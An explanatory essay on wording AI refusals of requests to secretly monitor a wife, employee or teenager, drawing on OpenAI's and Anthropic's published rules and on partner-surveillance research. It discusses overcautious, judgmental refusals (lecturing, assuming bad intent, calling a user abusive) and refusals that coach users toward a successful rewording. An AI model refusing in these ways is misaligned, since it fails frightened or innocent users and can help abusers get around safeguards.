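# How AI assistants should word refusals of requests to monitor another person

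## Monitoring requests and the ways an assistant can decline them

A monitoring request is a request to an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for help in watching another person's location, messages, accounts or activity. The person the user wants to watch, called the absent person here, takes no part in the conversation and so cannot object to anything in it. Assistants decline many monitoring requests, and the wording of a refusal matters to both people because the user acts on it and the absent person, who never sees it, has to live with what the user does next.

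Most of the difficulty comes from one request, "How can I see my wife's messages and location without her knowing?" In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) collected more than 200,000 posts from five public forums about infidelity and phone monitoring. The requests for technical help that they quote include a similar one, "How can I read my wife's Facebook messages?"

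An assistant has to decide whether to decline before it chooses its wording, and for the secret part of this request that decision is not hard. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid attempts to monitor people's private or sensitive information without their authorization, and a wife who does not know about the monitoring has not authorized it. Models are less strict in practice than this policy. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) found that they decline less often when the target is a spouse or partner than when it is a stranger.

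### The same words from different people

The sender might be a controlling husband who already decides which friends his wife sees and how much she spends, and who now wants to monitor her phone. This is called coercive control, a pattern of surveillance, isolation and pressure by which one person dominates another. The American sociologist Evan Stark developed the concept. Controlling or coercive behaviour is now an offence in England and Wales, where investigators must have regard to the Home Office's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023). Leeds City Council's *What is coercive control?* includes monitoring through phone tracking apps among its examples. An older version of the official guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance*, describes purposeful behaviour over time and expressly distinguishes it from a single incident. An assistant that has read only one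 sentence from a user can't see whether the request is part of such a pattern.

Technology-facilitated abuse is the broader term for using phones, accounts, trackers or other technology to control, watch or harass someone. UN bodies use a similar term. UN Women's *Digital abuse, trolling, stalking, and other forms of technology-facilitated violence against women* covers any act that digital tools assist or aggravate and that is likely to cause harm, including psychological or economic harm, and it mentions tracking through GPS and location apps. Under that definition, secret tracking can count as violence even if nobody physically harms the wife.

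A spouse who is afraid of her could type the same sentence. Suppose she has hit him, or has threatened to take the children abroad, and he wants to know when she is on her way home. (The sender could as easily be a woman, since the request doesn't give the user's sex.) Frightened users may not say that they are afraid. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) contains messages in which a user describes a controlling boyfriend at three levels of seriousness. In the most serious version, he goes through the user's phone when he is in a mood. In the mildest, he texts a lot when the user is out and likes to know that all is well, which could pass for affection. Someone who describes fear that faintly might not mention it at all in a short practical question.

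Another sender has a custody hearing in three weeks and believes the messages will prove that his wife drinks while looking after the children. Another suspects an affair. A husband who suspects an affair may be dangerous, though his motive sounds the most ordinary. Tseng and colleagues cite earlier research that identifies suspicion of infidelity as a leading trigger for partner violence in heterosexual couples. The wife also has an interest in keeping her messages private, even if she is having an affair. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) argues that intimate privacy deserves protection even where there is no abuse, and notes a tendency to see the unfaithful partner as a villain "who had it coming".

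A manager who wants to read one employee's private chats may have some authority that the husband lacks. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) groups household surveillance with employee monitoring, but an employer often owns the laptop and may lawfully log work on it, at least where staff know about the logging. That authority may not extend to reading private chats or to singling out one employee. Agreement also counts for less at work, because an employee who says no may fear losing the job. The two settings overlap in practice. Tseng and colleagues found forum members recommending workplace monitoring software to jealous partners and citing its use by companies as proof that it was legitimate.

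Parents have the authority to supervise a teenager to some degree, and they may set rules the teenager dislikes. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which a parent wants to monitor a son's messages, and the chatbot helps once the request is for the platform's built-in features or approved parental-control apps. The teenager still has some interests of his own, as do the friends whose messages are on his phone. Suggesting approved tools would not work for a husband who wants to monitor his wife, because he has no parental authority over her and using an approved app is still spying if she has not been told.

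### Four sample replies

An assistant could answer the husband's question in any of these ways, all of which withhold the secret method:

- Reply 1: "I can't help with that."
- Reply 2: "I won't help you stalk your wife. That is abusive."
- Reply 3: "I can only help if she has agreed."
- Reply 4: "I won't help you see her messages or location in secret, because she would have no say in it. If you would both like to know where the other is, you can turn on location sharing together, so that each of you sees it and either of you can switch it off. If you are worried about safety or custody, keep a dated record of what you yourself have seen and heard, save the messages she has sent you, and ask a domestic abuse service or a family lawyer how to use them."

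A hard refusal is a reply that declines and gives no substantive help. Reply 1 is the textbook case, and it matches almost word for word the example of the older style of refusal in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. Replies 2 and 3 are also hard refusals, although no user would take the three for the same answer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals more finely, using tools from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do with words in context. Much of its classification is based on face, the self-image that a person wants others to respect. Any refusal threatens face at least a little, and how much it threatens, and whose, depends largely on the rationale, the reason that the refusal gives.

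Li and colleagues distinguish refusals that give no reason from those that cite inability, the assistant's own rules, or the harm or wrongness of the act. Citing inability puts the blame on the speaker, citing a rule puts it on an outside authority, and an ethical objection puts it on the person who asked. Reply 1 gives no reason, so the husband may wonder whether the assistant is technically unable to help or suspects him of something. Reply 2 makes an ethical objection and adds what Li and colleagues call negative stance, an explicit judgment that the requested act is wrong. It also goes beyond judging the act, because "stalk" describes the husband's conduct toward his wife, about which the assistant knows almost nothing.

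Reply 3 is hard to classify. It contains no explicit refusal, so the husband has to infer one, and its reason is a condition he could meet. It sounds the friendliest of the short replies, and it at least mentions the wife's agreement.

Reply 4 is a safe completion, a reply that withholds the harmful part, briefly explains why, and gives as much safe help as it can. The term's meaning varies somewhat. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, use it for a training method that rewards replies for being helpful within safety limits, and they teach the model three modes of response. In the first, the model answers harmless questions directly. In the second, a safe completion in their narrow sense, it gives high-level, non-operational guidance on restricted subjects. In the third, refusal with redirection, it declines courteously and adds a brief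 rationale and constructive alternatives. Strictly speaking, Reply 4 belongs to this third mode. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for replies that keep the refusal and add an explanation and alternatives. The broader use suits monitoring requests better, because even a general overview of how to spy on a wife would be an unsuitable reply.

It also matters that Reply 4 includes specific alternatives. Li and colleagues distinguish an executed alternative, which gives substantive help in the refusal, from an offer to help with something else. If Reply 4 had stopped after its first sentence and asked whether the user wanted other ideas, a frightened person would have had nothing to act on unless they wrote again.

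OpenAI usually illustrates the approach with a question about igniting fireworks, where the person asking might be planning a display or building a bomb. The husband's purpose is also unclear, but he has said that his wife must not know about the monitoring. The assistant should refuse because of that secrecy, but since his purpose is unclear, it should refuse politely and address the needs he may have. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, includes a similar case in which a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim (OpenAI, 2025). The recommended reply declines to help with the forgery and suggests appeals, patient advocates and the hospital's billing department instead.

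### Four demands and where they collide

A refusal of this kind should name the absent person's interests, offer legitimate alternatives, avoid accusing the user, and avoid revealing which version of the request would succeed. Reply 1 meets the last two requirements by saying almost nothing. Reply 2 mentions the wife, but only as the victim of something the user may not be doing. Reply 3 reveals which version of the request would succeed. Reply 4 is the best, but it also has weaknesses because the requirements conflict with each other.

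The sharpest conflict is between giving a reason and avoiding coaching. Coaching means telling the user, on purpose or by accident, what to claim or how to reword a request so that it succeeds. Giving a reason treats the user with respect, as someone who can weigh it and perhaps accept it, but it also gives them information about the rule. Reply 3 states only the rule, and the controlling husband learns from it to say that his wife has agreed, which the assistant cannot check. Li and colleagues suggest that the stated rationale may affect whether users change their behaviour, lose trust in the model or rephrase the request, though they raise this as a motive for their study and did not measure it.

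Reply 4 also leaks information, because "She would have no say in it" implies that her say would make a difference. This leak does less harm than the one in Reply 3, which seems to imply that the assistant would grant the original request if she agreed. Under Reply 4, her agreement leads only to sharing that she helps set up, can see, and can end. A false claim that she consented therefore gives the husband no way to watch her in secret, provided the assistant still offers only open sharing when he makes that claim. Silence doesn't fully protect her either, since a user who receives Reply 1 knows that one wording failed and can try another.

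Asking users why they want to monitor someone is a bad way to decide whether to refuse, and OpenAI's rules prohibit it. The question sounds like an accusation to innocent users and invites guilty ones to give a prepared story.

Naming the wife's interests can also hurt. A man whose wife beat him the night before might read a reply that says she deserves to feel safe. If an ethical reason places responsibility on the requester, even a mild appeal to her interests leans toward blaming him. The assistant could avoid this by citing its own rules ("my guidelines don't allow that"), but the reply would then leave out her interests, the only reason that might persuade a jealous but decent husband to leave her phone alone. Reply 4's reason, that the wife would have no say in secret monitoring, is true whether she is faithful, having an affair, or violent. A battered husband may still find it galling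 to read about her having a say, but the sentence does not cast her as the victim or him as the culprit, which is about as much as one sentence can do when the assistant doesn't know more about the couple.

That reason fits the manager and the parent less well. Parents make many decisions in which a teenager has no say, so a refusal to help a parent secretly read a daughter's private messages would need another reason, perhaps her trust or her friends' privacy. A manager told that an employee has "no say" may think signed consent would solve the problem, even though the employee's wages depend on signing.

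The alternatives an assistant suggests can help one user but give another a means of control. Open location sharing works between partners who can each say no, but a wife under coercive control cannot safely refuse, and her husband may present the assistant's suggestion as what reasonable couples do. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* notes that advice can be technically right and still unsafe, and that in abuse cases its safety depends on who controls the device or account and whether access is consensual. A dated record carries a similar risk. A frightened parent may need one in court, but a controlling man can use one to document his wife's movements, so Reply 4 limits the record to what the user has witnessed and messages the user received.

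A smaller problem is that mentioning a domestic abuse service can sound accusatory. If the assistant mentions it first and without explanation, a husband who suspects an affair may think the assistant has decided he is an abuser. Reply 4 introduces the service with an "if" and lets the user decide whether the condition applies. An assistant could avoid all these risks by refusing without suggesting alternatives, but then a spouse who is afraid to go home would get the same unhelpful answer as an abusive one.

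## What developers' published rules say about the wording

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published documents that tell their models how to behave, including how to decline a request. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's is called a constitution. The companies agree that a refusal should not accuse the user, but they differ on whether it should give a reason.

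Both documents record what the developers want, and neither company claims that its models always comply. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* opens with a similar warning that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not match the ideals in the text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. The documents can show that OpenAI did not want its assistant to call a frightened husband a stalker, but not how often the assistant does so.

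### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

The Spec of 27 October 2025 ranks instructions by their authority. Root rules come first, and neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and guidelines come last. Users can override a guideline even indirectly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI reserves root rules for matters such as catastrophic risk, physical harm and breaking the law, and puts as many other instructions as it can at the guideline level.

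Under this ranking, the decision to refuse a monitoring request is partly separate from the wording of the refusal. Neither a husband making such a request nor the maker of the relationship-advice app he is using can override a root rule. But the app's maker has broad latitude over style and could probably ask for curt or warm refusals. Two products that run on the same model may therefore refuse the same request in quite different words.

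In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to safe completion, which it expected to make replies around safety boundaries more helpful and more transparent, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under the "Safe Complete" instruction, the assistant should give whatever help is safe instead of rejecting the whole request, unless the user openly states an illicit intent.

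It is unclear whether the husband's question falls under that exception. He has said that his wife must not know, and secretly reading another adult's messages is illegal in many places. On a strict reading, he has stated an illicit intent, and the assistant should simply refuse, much as Reply 1 does. But he hasn't said that he wants to hurt or control her, and he may not know that the law applies to a phone in his own house.

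In the Spec's forged-signature case, the user also asks openly for something illicit, and the recommended reply still suggests lawful routes. If that case is a guide, an assistant told of an illicit purpose can't help with the act itself but can still help with the problem behind it. Reply 4 treats the husband in the same way. The exception would matter more if he had written that he wanted to catch his wife and punish her. Even open location sharing would then be a poor suggestion, because he would have told the assistant how he meant to use it.

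OpenAI also bans preachy and shaming language in refusals, and the 2025 Spec pairs judgmental refusals with acceptable ones to show the difference. Reply 2 breaks this rule by using "stalk" and "abusive" in two short sentences. Whether the ban covers a refusal that mentions the wife is harder to judge, and depends on how the sentence treats the user. "She would have no say in it" describes her position without preaching, but "You should respect your wife's privacy" is preachy because it tells the husband what a decent man would do and implies that he needed telling.

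Under the Spec's privacy section, the assistant should respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people by directing the user to official channels where it can. For example, it should give someone who wants to reach a politician the office number, not the politician's personal number. This approach works well when the user has a legitimate purpose and an institution exists to handle it. The parent with a custody hearing can turn to the family court, which may be able to order the disclosure of evidence. The manager can probably turn to the company's legal or personnel department. A husband who suspects an affair has no official channel to his wife's messages, and his closest alternative is to talk to her.

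OpenAI has treated privacy as a firm limit since at least February 2025, when it released an earlier version of the rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced that version, lists detailed instructions for violating personal privacy as an example of something the model should never provide. The 2025 Spec's list of absolute "red lines" is less useful here, because its entry on mass surveillance does not cover one person monitoring another, however harmful that is.

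OpenAI makes two further commitments for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, that bear more directly on what a refusal should contain. The first is that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which supports mentioning a domestic abuse service even to a user who hasn't said he is afraid. The second is that people should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI meets this commitment mainly by publishing the Spec, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant has to give this husband a reason in the conversation.

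### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI replaced that text on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that the guidance now rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's short release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on context, memory, personalization and oversight and mentions adjustments to some default behaviours, but it does not mention refusals. The paired examples are best read as a record of what OpenAI wanted in 2025.

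The company's argument for dropping the style rules is that style should fit the person. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that preferences vary with language, culture and individual taste, and that the user's feedback and context show what they are. A monitoring request provides little of this evidence. The husband may have typed one sentence into a new conversation, and someone insulted by a refusal is more likely to close the window than to explain which tone he would have preferred. A rule against accusing people is also more than a matter of taste, because an accusation can be false.

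Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes a broader version of this objection in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He compared the old and new texts and noticed that OpenAI had removed references to kindness, and whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, along with the style guidance. He thinks that was a mistake, since loving humanity is not a style. Overall, he still finds the new Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

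Some of the new material helps the absent person. OpenAI describes care as attending to the circumstances of those affected, which Newsroom America lists alongside following social and professional norms. The wife is affected, although she is not a user and has given the model no instructions. Mowshowitz also found that the explanation of why root rules exist now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information and breaking the law, and less on physical harm. He disliked the change, but it is an improvement for monitoring requests, because most secret monitoring harms the person watched in ways that are not physical, at least at first.

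The new examples on privacy are about not spreading facts the user already knows, whereas the husband wants facts that his wife has not shared with him. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of the examples. In one, a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy asks it to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and the model should mention only dietary restrictions. In the other, a friend named Leo has recently stopped drinking, and the model should write an invitation to his birthday, with ramen and mini-golf, that doesn't mention his sobriety. Still, the example of Leo gives some weight to the interests of a person who is not in the conversation, without suggesting that the user is doing anything wrong.

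OpenAI now also asks the model to consider how users might react to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think again. Its example is an angry email that the sender would regret. The model may raise such points, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Reasons given in a refusal can work the same way. A jealous husband may have thought only about what his wife's messages would prove, but not about what would happen if she discovered that he had read them. The assistant can mention that to him once, but it should not tell him what he really wants from his marriage.

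The comparison is limited because a user's right to make his own mistakes covers sending his own email but not reading the messages on his wife's phone. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples several reasons all point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in a difficult case. Neither the email nor the birthday invitation shows how to word a refusal when the user may be either the victim or the abuser.

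### Anthropic's constitution and Claude's system prompts

Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment and sound values in Claude to relying on rules, and it tries to explain the rules it does impose. One reason is that training Claude on a narrow behavior can have broader effects. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when that did not serve the person, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

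Ending every refusal with the same hotline number may teach the model that mentioning a service is the same as helping. The number is useful to a spouse who is afraid to go home, but it gives little help to a parent worried about a teenager.

The constitution also lists conditions under which firm rules work better than judgment, including when mistakes would have severe consequences and when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Monitoring requests fit the last condition well, because the user can claim anything about his wife and the assistant can't check it. A controlling husband also gains much more by arguing the assistant out of its refusal than by changing its tone. By Anthropic's criteria, there is a good case for a firm rule against giving methods of secret monitoring and for leaving the wording of the refusal to judgment.

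Under the constitution, Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines. It may keep its reasons to itself, but it must make clear that it is not helping, or not helping fully. It should not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort. This rules out partial compliance, in which a reply gives general information on the subject without saying that it refuses. If the assistant answered the husband with three paragraphs on how phones share location data and never mentioned that it was leaving out the part he asked for, he might take this for incompetence and rephrase the question. More seriously, a frightened user would not know that she should look for help elsewhere.

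OpenAI's safe completion is less definite on this point. Its middle mode, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, allows high-level guidance on restricted subjects, but their description does not require the model to say what it has left out. Under the 2025 Spec, the assistant should be explicit when an instruction is beyond its capabilities, but a monitoring request is different because the assistant may well be able to describe spyware and chooses not to.

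Anthropic also warns against excessive caution. It does not want Claude's help to be watered-down or "refuse-if-in-doubt", and it wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults. The constitution's list of overcautious habits includes lecturing people who did not ask for moral guidance and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. For ambiguous messages, it suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same words and choosing the reply that works best across the whole group. For the husband's question, that group includes jealous, controlling and frightened spouses. This approach favors withholding the secret method, because the harm to some wives outweighs the convenience to other husbands, and wording the refusal politely, because many of the senders have done nothing wrong.

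Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it talks to, and its constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values to weigh when deciding whether to help. The constitution contains no instruction to mention those interests in the refusal. If someone asked for help monitoring their wife, Claude could refuse because of her privacy and say only that it won't help with this.

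Anthropic has been more specific in its system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and its advice there has changed. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic told Claude not to say why it was declining or what the request could lead to, on the grounds that such explanations come across as preachy and annoying. Claude was to offer alternatives where it could and otherwise keep the refusal to a sentence or two. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, Anthropic instead asked Claude to decline in a conversational tone without bullet points, saying that the extra care can make a refusal easier to take. Under the constitution, published in January 2026, Claude may give its reasons for declining but does not have to.

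Developers also adjust tone through ordinary product updates, outside these documents. OpenAI's release notes for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teaser phrases such as "If you want…". OpenAI was trying to make replies less irritating in general, but many refusals end with an offer in that form ("If you want, I can suggest other ways to…"). A model that uses fewer of these phrases might give the alternative straight away, which would help a frightened user, or it might leave the alternative out.

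### Policies addressed to users

Usage policies are rules for customers, not models, and they contain little guidance on tone, but they establish what developers regard as misuse. Anthropic and Google have had rules much like OpenAI's ban on monitoring private information without authorization. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy prohibited tracking a person's location or communications without their consent, and the December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

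All three policies are public, and each makes consent the condition for monitoring. This weakens the case against Reply 3 a little, since anyone can look up the condition. But few people read a usage policy before they ask about their wife, whereas the husband learns the condition from Reply 3 just when he can use it. An assistant can avoid that without keeping the policy secret, by not presenting consent as something the user can give on someone else's behalf.

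### Whether to give the reason

OpenAI leans towards giving a reason. In the mode that fits monitoring requests, its safe-completion training rewards a brief rationale. The 2026 Spec also values human agency, which involves strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. People understand less and choose worse when they don't know why the assistant refused. Giving a reason also stops the user from inventing one, as a husband who gets only Reply 1 may do.

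Another argument for giving the reason is that the wife is not in the conversation, and the refusal is probably the only time anyone will raise her interests with her husband before he acts. Neither company makes the argument in these terms. A refusal without a reason may still protect her from the method he asked about, but it gives him no cause to stop looking for another one.

Anthropic's prompt of May 2025 argues against explaining refusals on the grounds that people dislike the explanation. A moral reason is likely to sound presumptuous when the assistant knows only one sentence about the user's marriage, and it may be wrong about the marriage. A legal reason can also be wrong, because the assistant often doesn't know which country the user is in or who owns the phone. Any reason may also show the user what to claim next time. The constitution requires Claude to be honest about refusing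 but lets it decide whether to explain why, so it can withhold a reason that would insult the user or help them get around the refusal.

That compromise is sensible for requests in general but weaker for monitoring requests, where the absent person has so much to lose. The objections apply mostly to particular kinds of reason. A reason about the husband's motives is presumptuous, and a condition he can pretend to meet is coaching. A short statement about the wife's position is open to neither complaint to the same degree. The four sample replies fare differently under each set of rules:

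| | OpenAI's 2025 Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Claude's prompt of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply 1** ("I can't help with that") | Too little, unless the request counts as openly illicit | Honest about refusing, but unhelpful | Short enough, though alternatives would be better |
| **Reply 2** ("That is abusive") | Judgmental | Assumes bad intent on thin evidence | Preachy |
| **Reply 3** ("only… if she has agreed") | Polite, but no safe help | Leaves the refusal implicit | States a condition, which amounts to a reason |
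| **Reply 4** (reason and alternatives) | Closest fit | Acceptable, with the reason optional | Acceptable only without the reason |

Reply 2 fails under all of these rules. Reply 1 does better under Anthropic's rules on honesty than under OpenAI's on safe completion, because it hides nothing. However, a developer that objects to "refuse-if-in-doubt" help would be unlikely to recommend it as a model. Reply 3 is harder to judge under the constitution, because the husband can work out that the answer is no even though the assistant never says so.

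Under the May 2025 prompt, Reply 4 would have kept its alternatives but lost the clause "because she would have no say in it". It would still be courteous and useful to most people who might ask the question. But a jealous husband would learn that secret monitoring is unavailable without getting any reason to think it is unfair to his wife.

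## What studies of surveillance and abuse show about who asks

Anthropic advises imagining everyone who might send the same words, which is hard to do without knowing who those people are. No known study gives the mix of people who send monitoring requests to chatbots. The nearest evidence comes from research on people who watch their partners, people whose partners watch them, and the staff who deal with either group. This research can't show how likely it is that a husband who wants to read his wife's messages is dangerous, but it does explain why an assistant can't tell from his story whether he is.

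### How common partner monitoring is

Estimates depend heavily on what counts as monitoring. Input's *Americans are obsessed with digitally stalking their loved ones* reports a Norton survey in which nearly half of Americans admitted to cyberstalking a current or former partner. One in three had looked through a partner's phone, and one in ten had downloaded an app to monitor a partner. Men were 2.5 times as likely as women to monitor. Norton sells protection against such apps, so it gains from alarming figures, but people may also under-report behaviour that embarrasses them.

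Figures for victims are lower. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites a US government survey from 2016 and 2017, which found that intimate partners had stalked 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men. Women are at greater risk, but 5.2% of American men is several million people. An assistant that assumed all husbands who say they are afraid are lying would be wrong about many of them.

Neither survey shows who asks chatbots for help monitoring someone. Someone who already knows a partner's passcode has less need to ask, and a victim may not dare to type the question on a phone that someone else checks. A controlling partner might also ask many more times than a frightened one. Dangerous people could therefore make up a much larger or smaller share of the requests than of the population. The surveys and the studies of forums and abuse programmes also leave out managers and parents who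 want to monitor someone secretly, so what is known about partners may not apply to managers or parents.

### Suspicion and advice on infidelity forums

The people most like the jealous husband appear in the forum study by Tseng and colleagues. Three of their five forums dealt with infidelity, which partly explains why infidelity was such a common justification. Members discussed spyware, access to accounts, and ways to trick a partner into revealing information. The researchers combined measurement with a close reading of posts, classified the methods members used or recommended, and drew lessons for technologists who want to curb such surveillance.

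Bellini and colleagues (2021), in *So-called privacy breeds evil*, looked more closely at how posters explain themselves by analysing 556 stories of partner surveillance from infidelity forums. Many posters were boasting, advising others on how to avoid detection, or asking what to do next.

The stories tended to have three parts, according to Persuasive Lab's *Interdependent Privacy and Surveillance in Intimate Relationships* (2020), a summary of the study by a research group at the University of Lausanne. The poster first describes what made him suspicious, such as a change in his partner's behaviour, then explains how he began to gather evidence, and finally asks the forum for help. Someone who sends an assistant a one-sentence request may have a similar story and have left out the first two parts.

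Bellini and colleagues also describe four stages in a poster's attitude. In the first, he expects certain behaviour from his partner as proof of trust, often including open access to her information. In the second, his attitude changes because she seems to fall short. In the third, he may escalate the surveillance, or he may cut back because he feels reassured or lacks the technical skill to continue. Only people who stop are likely to reach the last stage, reflection, in which some realize they have violated their own values.

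If an assistant refuses to explain how to monitor someone, the user's lack of skill remains a reason to stop. Rosanna Bellini, the study's lead author, told Input that posters moved very quickly from suspicion to planning. She worried that easily available tools give people less time to think about the consequences. She suggested that internet providers could show a warning that snooping on a partner is illegal, with links to support for the underlying worry. Reply 4 also gives a reason and suggests another source of help.

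Some posters might listen if an assistant gave a reason for refusing. One wrote that he was "fighting the urge to be one of those controlling guys" and had made himself stop searching his partner's phone every night because it was making him crazy. If the urge returned, he could easily send an assistant the husband's question. He may be unusual, since Input reports little evidence of remorse among people who monitor their partners.

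The forum studies are limited evidence of who asks chatbots for help monitoring someone. The researchers could not check the stories and heard from only one member of each couple, so Bellini and colleagues write of "potential" perpetrators. People who post long accounts on an infidelity forum may also differ from people who ask a chatbot a short question in private.

### Reasons that an honest user might also give

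Suspected cheating is the main reason people give on the forums, but they give other reasons too. In Norton's survey, 44% of those who had monitored a partner said they didn't trust the partner, and 38% said they were just curious. Pursuit's *How digital devices can become weapons in our relationships* describes a study in which 35 people who had used technology harmfully against partners wrote short fictional stories about such behaviour. Anger came up most often in the stories.

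Care and safety appear more clearly in a later study that Bellini wrote alone, *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (2024), which pooled seven research projects involving 152 abusive partners. All were attending intervention programmes, which try to change abusers' behaviour. One man had kept his children off social media because he feared online predators, and then applied the same rule to their mother. He told the group, "You gotta protect your family." Others had installed home security systems, supposedly to protect the women they were watching.

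A well-known account of such reasons in criminology comes from the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who argued in 1957 that young offenders mostly accept the rules they break and excuse themselves in advance through "techniques of neutralization". They listed five: denying responsibility, denying that anyone was hurt, denying that the person hurt is a real victim, condemning the people who condemn them, and appealing to a higher loyalty.

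Accounts of partner monitoring fit this list fairly well. A man who thinks his wife is cheating may feel she has forfeited her privacy, which is a way of denying that she is a victim. One man in Bellini's study blamed a "red mist" for his behaviour, and another said that fighting by phone was not as bad as smashing plates. When a facilitator asked a third man about his harassing texts, he said that everyone sends nasty texts and that people who deny it aren't honest. Saying that the monitoring protects the family is an appeal to a higher loyalty. The claimed right to know fits less well, because a man who believes his wife owes him open access may not think he is breaking a rule.

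If Sykes and Matza are right that the excuse comes before the act, the user may still be persuading himself when the assistant refuses. A sentence about the wife's position would then challenge the idea that there is no victim, while an accusation would give him a critic to condemn. Much of the evidence can't show whether this is right, because the men in the programmes were explaining things they had already done.

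The theory does not help detect lies. A controlling father who writes "I have to protect my children" is appealing to a higher loyalty, but the same statement is true when the mother drinks while looking after the children. An assistant that treated familiar excuses as signs of guilt would wrongly suspect many honest people, because abusers tend to use reasons that other people accept.

### What frightened people ask for

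Most of the survivors in these studies wanted to find out whether someone was watching them. *Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019) analysed consultations in which technology experts advised survivors about their devices and accounts. Some of these consultations uncovered spyware or other weaknesses. Survivors' fear of being watched is realistic. *Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Abuse* (Wilson, 2021) notes that when someone escapes to a family shelter at night, staff quickly ask them to turn off their phone because the abuser has probably put spyware on it.

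A few survivors want something closer to monitoring. For *The Role of Computer Security Customer Support in Helping Survivors*, Zou, McDonald and colleagues (2021) searched 18,900 customer support cases at a large security company and found 53 in which the customer clearly named an intimate partner as the attacker. One customer was blocking messages from a "wife's/future ex-wife's" account and wanted them sent to an email address instead, to show a lawyer. A support director at one of the companies in the study remembered customers who thought their husbands were hacking their computers and wanted staff to trace the husbands' internet addresses.

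The first of these customers wanted a record of messages that the wife had already sent them, which would not invade her privacy. The others wanted information about the suspected attacker. A frightened person might want either, to prove the abuse in court or to find out who is behind it, but Zou and colleagues did not set out to count such requests. Some frightened spouses plausibly want to know when a violent partner is on the way home, but these studies don't show how common they are.

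Shame can keep survivors from explaining why they are asking. In *Negotiating victimhood*, McAulay (2025) interviewed forty queer British men about abuse by male partners. Many associated being a victim with weakness and powerlessness, and they explained their situation to themselves in ways that avoided the label. McAulay describes these explanations using a list of rationalizations that the sociologists Kathleen Ferraro and John Johnson developed from Sykes and Matza's work on offenders. Victims as well as offenders may therefore play down abuse.

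Other people's reactions can add to the shame. One customer in the study by Zou and colleagues had changed phones many times, obtained a restraining order and spent a lot of money. She wrote that the problem had almost driven her to suicide. The support agent told her not to worry about her devices if she had the company's product installed. After several answers like that, a person may well ask the next helper only the technical question.

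### Advice for support staff at security companies

Zou and colleagues also asked how staff should answer such customers, so their study is the closest human precedent for wording a refusal. They held focus groups with 17 counsellors, lawyers, managers and other professionals who work with survivors, then put the professionals' suggestions to 11 customer support workers at four security companies.

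The professionals wanted staff to acknowledge fear in plain words, and one counsellor suggested "it sounds like you're having a really hard time." They objected to an agent's promise to "resolve" the problem, because one chat is unlikely to end a campaign of abuse. A legal advocate thought staff could give a survivor "bad news without completely turning them down". An assistant can follow this advice by declining to read the wife's messages but still helping with the problem behind the request, and by not promising that a dated record will win a custody case.

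All five groups of professionals favoured referring people to support services without first checking whether they were victims. A paralegal reasoned that people who don't need a domestic violence helpline won't call it, but those who do might. But three of the groups warned against labelling customers, because repeating words such as "abuse" or "victim" may offend people who aren't survivors and push the label on survivors who aren't ready for it. The professionals advised staff to use the customer's own terms, for example by saying "ex-partner" if the customer does.

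Support staff were more cautious. One director thought that agents should stay neutral because the person the customer accuses also has rights. Another employee proposed asking customers for examples of how they had been victimized. Zou and colleagues warn that such questions could re-traumatize people and argue that offering a referral isn't taking sides. Their argument is stronger on referrals, since giving a customer a helpline number does nothing to the accused partner.

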